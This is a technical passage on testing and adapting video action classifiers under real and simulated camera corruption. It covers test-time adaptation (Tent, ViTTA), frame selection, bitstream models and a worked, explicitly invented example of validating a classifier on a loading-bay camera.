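### When adaptation makes things worse

Many adaptation methods come from image classification, where large, varied batches are easy to collect. One of them, Tent, updates the scale and shift in the normalization layers to make predictions more confident. In networks such as TANet, it also replaces the layers' training statistics with those of the current batch. Lin and colleagues compared Tent with ViTTA in several conditions. The table gives TANet's accuracy on Kinetics-400.

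| Condition | No adaptation | Tent | ViTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption, eight clips at a time | 37.2% | 41.1% | 48.9% |
| One corruption, one clip at a time | 37.2% | 31.4% | 48.7% |
| One clip at a time, grouped by class | 37.2% | 8.8% | 45.0% |
| New corruption for every clip | 40.0% | 27.3% | 42.8% |

A single clip gives poor estimates of the mean and variance because the estimates reflect the clip's content as well as its corruption. ViTTA's running averages largely solve this problem. TeCo worked about equally well with batches of 8 to 64 clips, but Yi and colleagues did not list results for a single clip.

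Long runs of one class are harmful for a similar reason. If every recent clip shows someone walking, the average features describe walking. A method that pulls this average towards the average of all training classes may remove the features that identify the action. In the grouped test, Tent's accuracy was less than a quarter of the unadapted network's.

Many real streams are harder than this test. Kinetics-400 has about 50 test videos per class, so the class changes after about 50 clips. A camera in a quiet corridor may produce 900 four-second clips of the same scene in an hour. If someone then falls, the classifier has been adapting for an hour to footage without any falls. Pausing adaptation when the scene or the predicted label stays the same might help, although a constant label can also mean that adaptation has already failed.

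When corruption changes rapidly, ViTTA's running averages reflect a mixture that matches no single clip. In a test with rapidly changing corruption and some clean clips, ViTTA's gain on Kinetics-400 shrank from 11.5 points to 2.8 for TANet and fell to 0.2 for Video Swin. ViTTA handles slower changes better. When Lin and colleagues switched Gaussian noise on and off about every 500 videos, ViTTA recovered its clean accuracy soon after the noise stopped. It should therefore work better on video with fog that comes and goes over hours than on a server's uploads from many different cameras.

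### Leaving the base model in place

Two newer approaches avoid updating the main network during use. *Instant Video Models* (2025) adds small modules, called stabilizing adapters, to image networks that run on video. These networks process each frame separately, so noise that changes between frames can make their output flicker even when the scene is still. The adapters carry information over from earlier frames.

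The simplest stabilizer is a running average of features, which shows the tradeoff a learned adapter has to balance between reducing noise and keeping up with motion. If each new frame has a weight of 0.2, the average cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a third but lags about four frames behind. A coin sliding across a still table at 5 pixels per frame would appear about 20 pixels behind its true position. An adapter that detects motion could average over more frames on the table and fewer around the coin.

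Stable output can be wrong, as the flip rate showed, and a stabilizer can preserve a wrong label. Video classifiers already combine frames, so a gain for an image network may not carry over to them. Averaging over time does not remove a thumbprint or fixed-pattern noise.

*Robust-TO* (2026) instead selects trustworthy frames, which suits faults that affect only part of a clip. In the earlier example of a packet lost from frame 20 of the coin clip, a selector could drop the two damaged frames that reach the classifier, 31 and 46, and leave six intact ones.

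Dropping frames changes the timing, though. The classifier would receive frames 1 and 16, then nothing until frame 61, so the coin would seem to jump. This would probably matter little on Kinetics, but on SSv2 it could do as much harm as a lower frame rate. A classifier that also receives each frame's timestamp might be more robust.

Selection also depends on recognizing damage correctly. A frozen picture can look sharp, so a selector that checks only image quality would accept it. Frames in which a person falls are likely to be blurred, so a selector that prefers sharp frames might discard the fall. The decoder often has better information, since it can record which frames had missing packets and which later frames depend on them. When fog or dirt affects every frame, the selector may have no reliable frames to choose from.

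### Testing these methods fairly

A test of corruption training should hold out whole families of corruption. Training on Gaussian noise and testing on shot noise mostly measures performance on a kind of corruption the classifier has already seen, as the results for 3D ResNet-18 show. A stricter test would train the classifier on noise and blur and measure its accuracy under fog, compression and packet loss. A report on a classifier trained for one known camera should describe the result as performance on known corruptions.

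For a trained network, a report should give clean accuracy before and after the new training. For an adapting network, the report should also give accuracy on clean clips that follow a corrupted stretch, because a network that has adjusted to fog may need time to readjust to clear video.

Adaptation introduces choices that can change a score without changing the method, so a report should state:

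- how many unlabelled clips the network used, and whether it was later scored on the same clips;
- the order of the clips, the batch size and the longest run of one class;
- whether the network returned to its original weights before each new corruption or severity;
- the source of any clean reference statistics;
- the delay and memory per clip;
- which data the researchers used to choose settings such as the learning rate.

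Choosing settings on the corrupted test clips can make a method look better than it is. Lin and colleagues compared choices of layers on corrupted UCF101 clips, then used the best choice on all three datasets. Their UCF101 result may therefore be slightly too high, while the Kinetics-400 and SSv2 results provide a more independent check. Yi and colleagues compared several TeCo settings on the same Kinetics subset they used for their main result. The scores varied only from 56.2% to 56.9%, far less than the gain of 7.5 points, so this choice cannot explain the improvement.

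For a live camera, the most informative test is to run the adapting classifier and an unadapted copy on the same long recording, in its original order, with clean periods, gradual changes and long stretches in which nothing happens. Comparing the two on a labelled sample, with extra clips of rare events such as falls, would show whether adaptation still helps after several hours and which classes it has harmed.

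## Checking whether results hold on a real camera stream

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far come from good footage that software corrupted. They are useful for a real camera only if a classifier that stays accurate under simulated noise or packet loss also stays accurate under the real kind. Direct evidence on this is scarce, especially for video, so a tester usually has to check it on recordings from that camera.

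### Simulated corruption and new photographs

The largest comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), uses still images. It covers 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, using existing pictures altered by software, and others were natural, using unaltered pictures from a different source.

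Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of clean accuracy. They fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the new pictures from accuracy on the old ones. A network's effective robustness is its distance above that curve:

$$\rho = A_{\text{new}} - \beta(A_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose ordinary networks with 75% accuracy on the old pictures typically score 63% on the new ones. A network that scores 75% and 65% then has an effective robustness of 2 points.

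Among networks with special training or extra data, robustness to simulated corruption correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. It explained about 6% of the variation. The correlation for robustness to attacks was −0.05.

The ImageNetV2 result is limited evidence about cameras, because the dataset contains ordinary photographs with no particular noise, fog or compression. It shows that resistance to corruption doesn't make a network better at handling new photographs in general, but it doesn't show whether simulated noise predicts the effect of real noise.

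At about the same time, Hendrycks and other researchers reported a more favourable result, that robustness to simulated corruption does help on real blurry photographs. The two findings are compatible because simulated and real blur both average neighbouring pixels, while ImageNetV2 shares no such corruption with the simulations. Robustness is most plausibly transferred to real images when the simulation reproduces the physical process that corrupts them.

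Taori and colleagues also found that brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted accuracy on new datasets better than most other corruptions. But training on these two gave no substantial effective robustness on those datasets, so a corruption that is useful for testing may not be useful for training.

### Neighbouring frames of real video

Gu et al. and Shankar et al. built tests from video frames that look alike to people but that image classifiers label differently. Taori et al. ran their networks on two of these test sets, which contain 1,109 and 2,530 central frames. A network passes on a central frame only if it labels that frame and all its neighbours, up to ten on either side, correctly.

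Networks trained on attacked images were more accurate on the worst neighbouring frame than their accuracy on the central frames predicted, by an average of 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. But they were less accurate on the central frames. Among ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst neighbouring frame by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second, so the ordinary network was still the better choice by this strict test.

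Scoring a network on the worst of 20 neighbouring frames exaggerates how often a video classifier would fail, because a video classifier combines many frames. A network that makes independent errors on 1% of frames will get at least one of 20 neighbours wrong 18% of the time. These tests are more relevant to image networks that label a stream frame by frame.

### UCF101-DS and a reversed ranking

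For action recognition, Schiappa and colleagues collected UCF101-DS, the set of unusual real videos mentioned earlier. It has 4,708 clips from 47 of the UCF101 classes, with 63 kinds of shift in 15 categories. MViT, the transformer, was typically more robust than the convolutional ResNet50 when both were trained on ordinary UCF101 clips, but less robust when both were trained on corrupted clips.

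The published scores show where this reversal comes from. The table uses them to estimate the ratio of each network's accuracy on UCF101-DS after corrupted training to its accuracy after ordinary training.

| Training clips | ResNet50 | MViT |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial corruptions | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| Temporal corruptions | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| PixMix | 1.12 | 0.58 |
| Spatial and temporal mixed | 1.06 | 0.71 |

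ResNet50 improved moderately, but MViT lost between 29% and 48% of its accuracy, so most of the reversal comes from MViT getting worse. Unsuitable training settings might have caused such a large loss, and repeated training runs would help show whether they did.

UCF101-DS is also weak evidence about how cameras affect classifiers. Schiappa and colleagues' categories include style, scenery and actor, which have nothing to do with the sensor. Lighting and occlusion are more relevant, but the clips show different performances from those in UCF101. A classifier may fail on a dark clip because of the darkness or because the person moves unusually, and nobody can tell which without a bright copy of the same clip.

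ImageNet-ES contains still images taken under different lighting and camera sensor settings, and ARID contains videos of human actions filmed in the dark. Both can reveal whether a classifier fails in poor light, but they can't replace recordings from the tester's own camera, which has its own sensor, noise removal and encoder.

### Simulated and real weather in GRAPE-Bench

*GRAPE-Bench* allows a closer comparison because it has simulated and real versions of the same conditions. Its real part contains 572 driving videos, including 190 in rain, 109 in snow, 153 at night and 100 in fog, with three questions about each video. In tests by He and colleagues, some models ranked differently on the two parts. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) and Cosmos-Reason2 (32 billion).

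| Condition | Gemma 4, simulated | Cosmos-Reason2, simulated | Gemma 4, real | Cosmos-Reason2, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 70.8 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Snow | 68.8 | 65.4 | 72.5 | 77.7 |
| Night | 74.7 | 67.9 | 73.2 | 80.2 |
| Fog | 73.1 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 87.3 |

Gemma leads the other model by 3 to 7 points in every simulated condition but trails it by 5 to 7 points in every real one, so someone who chose between them using the simulated videos would have picked the worse model for real video.

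Most of the ranking still holds, though. He and colleagues tested 23 models on both the simulated and the real driving videos, which gives 253 pairs of models to compare. The order within a pair differed between the average simulated score and the overall real score for 39 pairs, about 15%. Simulation was therefore a fair guide to which models were broadly good, but it was unreliable for choosing between models with similar scores.

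The reversals may not be due to the weather. The two parts differ in their scenes and questions, as He and colleagues note. Gemma's deficit on real videos is also about the same in rain, snow, darkness and fog, whereas it would probably vary if it came from how each model handles a particular condition. Testing both models on clear-weather videos from the same real sources, with similar questions, would help settle this.

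He and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, on up to 30,924 questions about simulated corruption. Its accuracy on the real videos rose from 76.7% to 81.1%, with gains of 3 to 6 points in each of the four conditions. This is encouraging, but the training also taught the model to answer this style of question. The main results don't include a model trained on clean copies of the same videos, which would show how much of the gain came from the corruption.

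A further experiment shows why accuracy on simulated videos is a poor basis for choosing training settings. The experiment trained two versions of the model for the same time at different learning rates. They scored almost the same on simulated videos (87.4% and 87.3%) but differed on real ones (75.0% and 81.8%). The version with the higher learning rate, which scored 75.0%, was less accurate on real videos than the untrained model.

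### Streams that do not decode

Benchmarks made of frames contain only clips that decoded successfully. On a real link, the decoder may produce no frames, for instance if it missed the settings at the start of the stream. If the tester drops these clips, the reported accuracy is too high. For example, if 5% of clips fail to decode and the classifier is 90% accurate on the rest, the system labels only 85.5% of all clips correctly.

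Some researchers avoid the decoder by training networks directly on compressed files. *Bitstream Action Recognition is Byte Modeling* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents BRACE, which learns from pairs of intact and damaged files. A fixed copy of the network reads the intact file, and a second copy learns to produce similar features and class probabilities from the damaged one. Training skips this matching step when the fixed copy's prediction has low confidence.

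In *ByteAction*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) damage each file twice, once lightly and once heavily, and train the network to make the same prediction for both versions, without using the intact file. They also arrange the bytes in a rectangle and erase random blocks or stripes, so the network can't depend on any one part of the file.

Both studies use a simulator that flips bits in random bytes, deletes bytes, or does both. The table shows percentage accuracy on Stanford40, a set of still photographs in 40 action classes. ByteFormer is the older byte-reading network that both methods build on, and it was trained only on intact files.

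| Network | Intact | 12% of bytes damaged | 30% | 42% | 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, from pixels | 87.6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ByteFormer | 61.3 | 53.4 | 25.6 | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| BRACE | 63.0 | 59.2 | 45.7 | 32.0 | 18.2 |
| ByteAction | 62.0 | 59.3 | 50.6 | 41.7 | 26.8 |

ConvNeXt's scores of zero are below the 2.5% expected from guessing because every file that fails to decode counts as an error. Even at the lightest setting, only about 1% of files or fewer decode.

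BRACE is about 25 points less accurate than ConvNeXt on intact files, so it is more useful as a backup than as a replacement. Suppose every file is either intact or damaged at the lightest setting, and none of the damaged files decodes. BRACE alone would beat ConvNeXt alone only if more than about 29% of files were damaged. If 5% were damaged, using BRACE for just those files would raise overall accuracy from 83.2% to 86.1%.

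These results may not carry over to a camera stream. The tests use single JPEG photographs, whereas a video decoder can usually recover at the next complete picture. Scattered errors in 12% of the bytes are also more typical of a failing storage card or an unprotected radio link than of an internet connection, which normally loses whole packets. None of these studies has shown that a network can recognize actions from the damaged bytes of encoded video.

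### Corrupting features instead of pixels

Some systems classify features extracted from the video rather than the pixels themselves. *RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) recognizes the hand signals of Chinese traffic police from the positions of 17 body joints and a short summary of the colours around the officer. A separate program, MediaPipe, finds the joints in each frame and gives each joint a confidence score.

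In this design, a tester can simulate corruption by altering the joint positions, which is quick and easy to repeat, or by altering the picture and running MediaPipe again. Li, Gao and Fu did both and measured performance with macro-F1, which combines missed signals and false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes.

| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Clean, full test set | 91.7% |
| Corrupted features, full test set | 91.0% |
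| Motion blur in the picture, three videos | 88.0% |
| Low light in the picture, three videos | 81.0% |

Judging by the feature test, corruption lowers the score by less than one point, but the score in low light is almost 11 points below the clean one. The three videos may be harder than the rest of the test set, so the difference isn't an exact measure of the loss. Still, it is large enough that using the system at night based on the feature test alone would be risky.

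The difference may arise because the feature test lowers a joint's confidence when it removes the joint, and RSC-GestureNet gives less weight to joints with low confidence. In a dark picture, however, MediaPipe may place a wrist in the wrong position with high confidence, so the classifier would not reduce that joint's weight. The same problem can arise in any system with several stages, so a tester should corrupt the input to the earliest stage and run all the later stages on the result.

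### Recording good and degraded copies

None of this evidence can tell a tester how a particular classifier will do on a particular camera. That takes recordings in which the same events appear in a good and a degraded version. The source of the good version depends on the corruption:

| Corruption | Good version | Degraded version |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and lost packets | High-quality recording saved inside the camera | Stream that reaches the classifier |
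| Sensor noise and low light | Second camera with a larger lens and sensor | Ordinary camera |
| Dirt on the lens | Second camera with a clean lens | Ordinary camera |
| Fog, rain and snow | Similar actions filmed in clear weather | Ordinary camera in bad weather |

The last row doesn't give true pairs, so differences between the performances add to the uncertainty. Two cameras also differ in viewpoint and colour. To check whether this affects accuracy, the tester can run the classifier on video from both cameras in good light with a good connection. The two accuracies should then be nearly equal.

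The numbers in this example are invented. A camera above a loading bay sends video over a wireless link, and its picture is noisy at night. The tester mounts a better camera beside it, saves that camera's video locally, and collects 600 pairs of night clips from 60 separate recordings. People label the better camera's clips, because labels made from the degraded clips would miss actions that viewers can't see in them. In 18 pairs, the degraded clip doesn't decode, but it stays in the test and counts as an error.

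### Estimating noise from variance and mean

The shot-noise formula needs *N*, the number of photons that a white pixel collects. A tester can estimate it from a still scene. Suppose a pixel collects *K* photons and the camera multiplies this count by a gain *g*, then adds electronic noise with variance σ². The variance of a photon count equals its mean, so the pixel's average value μ and its variance *V* are

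$$\mu = g\,\mathbb{E}[K], \qquad V = g^2\,\mathbb{E}[K] + \sigma^2 = g\mu + \sigma^2$$

A plot of variance against mean is therefore a straight line. Its slope is the gain, and its height at μ = 0 is the variance of the electronic noise.

In the example, the tester films a card with three grey patches and measures how much each pixel varies over time. The patches have means of 20, 60 and 120 grey levels and variances of 14, 34 and 64. Plotting variance against mean gives a straight line with a slope of 0.5 that meets the vertical axis at 4, so the electronic noise has a standard deviation of √4 = 2 levels. A white pixel at level 255 corresponds to 255 / 0.5 = 510 photons, which is the value of *N* for the simulation.

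The tester has to measure each pixel's variance over time, because variance across the pixels of one frame would include the sensor's fixed pattern, such as stripes. Averaging many frames of an evenly lit surface removes most of the random noise and gives an estimate of that pattern. Flickering lamps can also inflate the variance, so steady light is best.

The line is straight only if pixel values are proportional to the light. If the camera provides no raw values, the tester can undo the brightness curve applied to the stored values, as in the simulation of shot noise. Noise removal and compression may still bend the line. In that case, the estimate describes only the noise that remains after processing, which is no longer independent between pixels.

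### Logging bit rate and packet loss

The tester needs the encoder's settings, the bit rate and a log of which packets were lost. An average loss rate is not enough because it doesn't show whether packets were lost singly or in bursts.

A simple model of bursts switches between a good state, in which every packet arrives, and a bad state, in which every packet is lost. Let *a* be the chance of moving from good to bad at each packet and *b* the chance of moving back. Then

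$$\text{loss rate} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad \text{average burst length} = \frac{1}{b}$$

Suppose the logged loss rate is 0.5% and the average burst is four packets long. Then *b* = 0.25 and *a* ≈ 0.00126, so a burst starts about once every 800 packets.

In the earlier coin clip, losing any of 100 packets could damage a frame that the classifier receives. With independent losses at a rate of 0.5%, at least one of these packets is lost in 39% of clips. With the bursts described above, only about 13% of clips lose one or more, although the damage in those clips is typically worse. A simulation with the right loss rate but independent losses would therefore corrupt about three times as many clips as it should.

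The tester should also log repeated frames, timestamp gaps and the length of complete outages. The simulation should include clips that don't decode, at the same rate as on the real link.

### Comparing the simulation with the stream

With these settings, the tester applies the simulation to the good copies and runs three candidate classifiers on all versions. The invented results are:

| Classifier | Good copies | Real degraded copies | Simulated copies |
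|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 72% | 80% |
| B | 84% | 77% | 78% |
| C | 79% | 70% | 71% |

The simulation predicts the accuracy of B and C to within one point, but it predicts only half of A's drop in accuracy. A ranks first in the simulation, while B ranks first on the real stream, 5 points ahead of A. This lead is unlikely to be chance, because the margin of error for the difference is about 3 points if exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 15% of the clips.

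The tester can then look at clips that A classifies correctly in the simulated version but not in the real one. Suppose most of them show fast movement, and the real copies have faint trails behind moving people. Then the camera is probably averaging neighbouring frames to remove noise, which the simulation doesn't do. If the camera allows it, the tester can switch noise removal off for an hour and see whether A's accuracy improves.

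The tester then adds frame averaging to the simulation and adjusts its strength until the simulated clips match the real ones. After this adjustment, agreement on the same 600 pairs proves little, because the tester chose the settings to produce it. A second set of 600 pairs gives an independent check:

| Classifier | Real degraded copies, new pairs | Revised simulation, new pairs |
|---|---|---|
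| A | 73% | 75% |
| B | 76% | 77% |
| C | 70% | 70% |

The revised simulation gives the right order, and its largest error is 2 points. Averages can still match because errors cancel out, such as too much noise and too little blur, so the tester should repeat the comparison for each action and separately for clips with and without lost packets.

If the simulation still ranks the classifiers wrongly, the tester should use the real recordings to choose which one to install. The simulation may still be useful for finding faults. The tester should also check any guarantee for a specified corruption against real recordings.

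### Choosing a classifier and setting limits

The best classifier depends on how often the stream is degraded. In the first set of results, A leads by 4 points on good footage and B leads by 5 on degraded footage, so A is more accurate overall unless more than 4/9 (about 44%) of the clips are degraded. But the loading bay's operator may need a minimum accuracy at night, when fewer people are around to notice an accident.

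Suppose the operator requires at least 70% at night. Resampling the 60 recordings gives a 95% confidence interval of 73% to 81% for B and 67% to 77% for A, so only B clearly meets the requirement. If the most important label is "person falling", the test also needs enough falls. If B recognizes all 60 of 60 independently staged falls, its miss rate for such falls is below 5% with 95% confidence, though real falls may look different.

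The revised simulation can now estimate what happens at loss rates that the recordings don't contain. For B at night, the invented results are:

| Packet loss | Simulated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79% |
| 0.5% | 77% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 2% | 70% |
| 4% | 59% |

The simulation overestimated accuracy by up to 2 points on the new pairs, and the limited number of clips adds about 3 points of uncertainty. The tester therefore requires a simulated accuracy of at least 75%, which sets the limit at 1% packet loss. The tester should then check this limit on the real equipment, using network software to discard packets until the loss reaches 1% while the encoder and decoder are running.

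Fog is harder because nobody can produce it on demand. If the recordings contain no dense fog, the limit should be the densest fog recorded, even if the simulation predicts good accuracy in denser fog.

### Monitoring after installation

A limit is useful only if the operator can notice when the stream crosses it. Several measurements need no labels:

- the rate and burst length of packet losses, the bit rate, and the share of clips that don't decode;
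- the noise in a part of the picture that never moves;
- the sharpness of fixed edges, such as a door frame, which falls when the lens is dirty or out of focus;
- the share of clips that receive each label, and the classifier's average confidence.

When a measurement passes its limit, the system can warn the operator, send clips to a person or stop giving labels. On the clean traffic-police test, withholding the least certain tenth of its labels cut *RSC-GestureNet*'s error rate from 6.7% to 3.2%. This doesn't show that its confidence stays reliable in the dark, so a tester should repeat the test on degraded recordings.

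Some problems can lower accuracy without changing the input measurements, so the operator still needs to label some clips regularly. A random sample of 200 clips a month gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points at 75% accuracy. That is enough to detect a serious failure, but detecting a gradual loss of 2 or 3 points would take several months of samples. Rare events need a separate sample, because 200 random clips from a loading bay may not contain a single fall.

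A camera software update can change the noise removal, exposure or encoder. The operator should keep the grey card and a short list of staged actions, and repeat both tests after every update. If the line of variance against mean has moved, or accuracy on the staged actions has fallen, the old limits no longer apply and the tester has to record new pairs.
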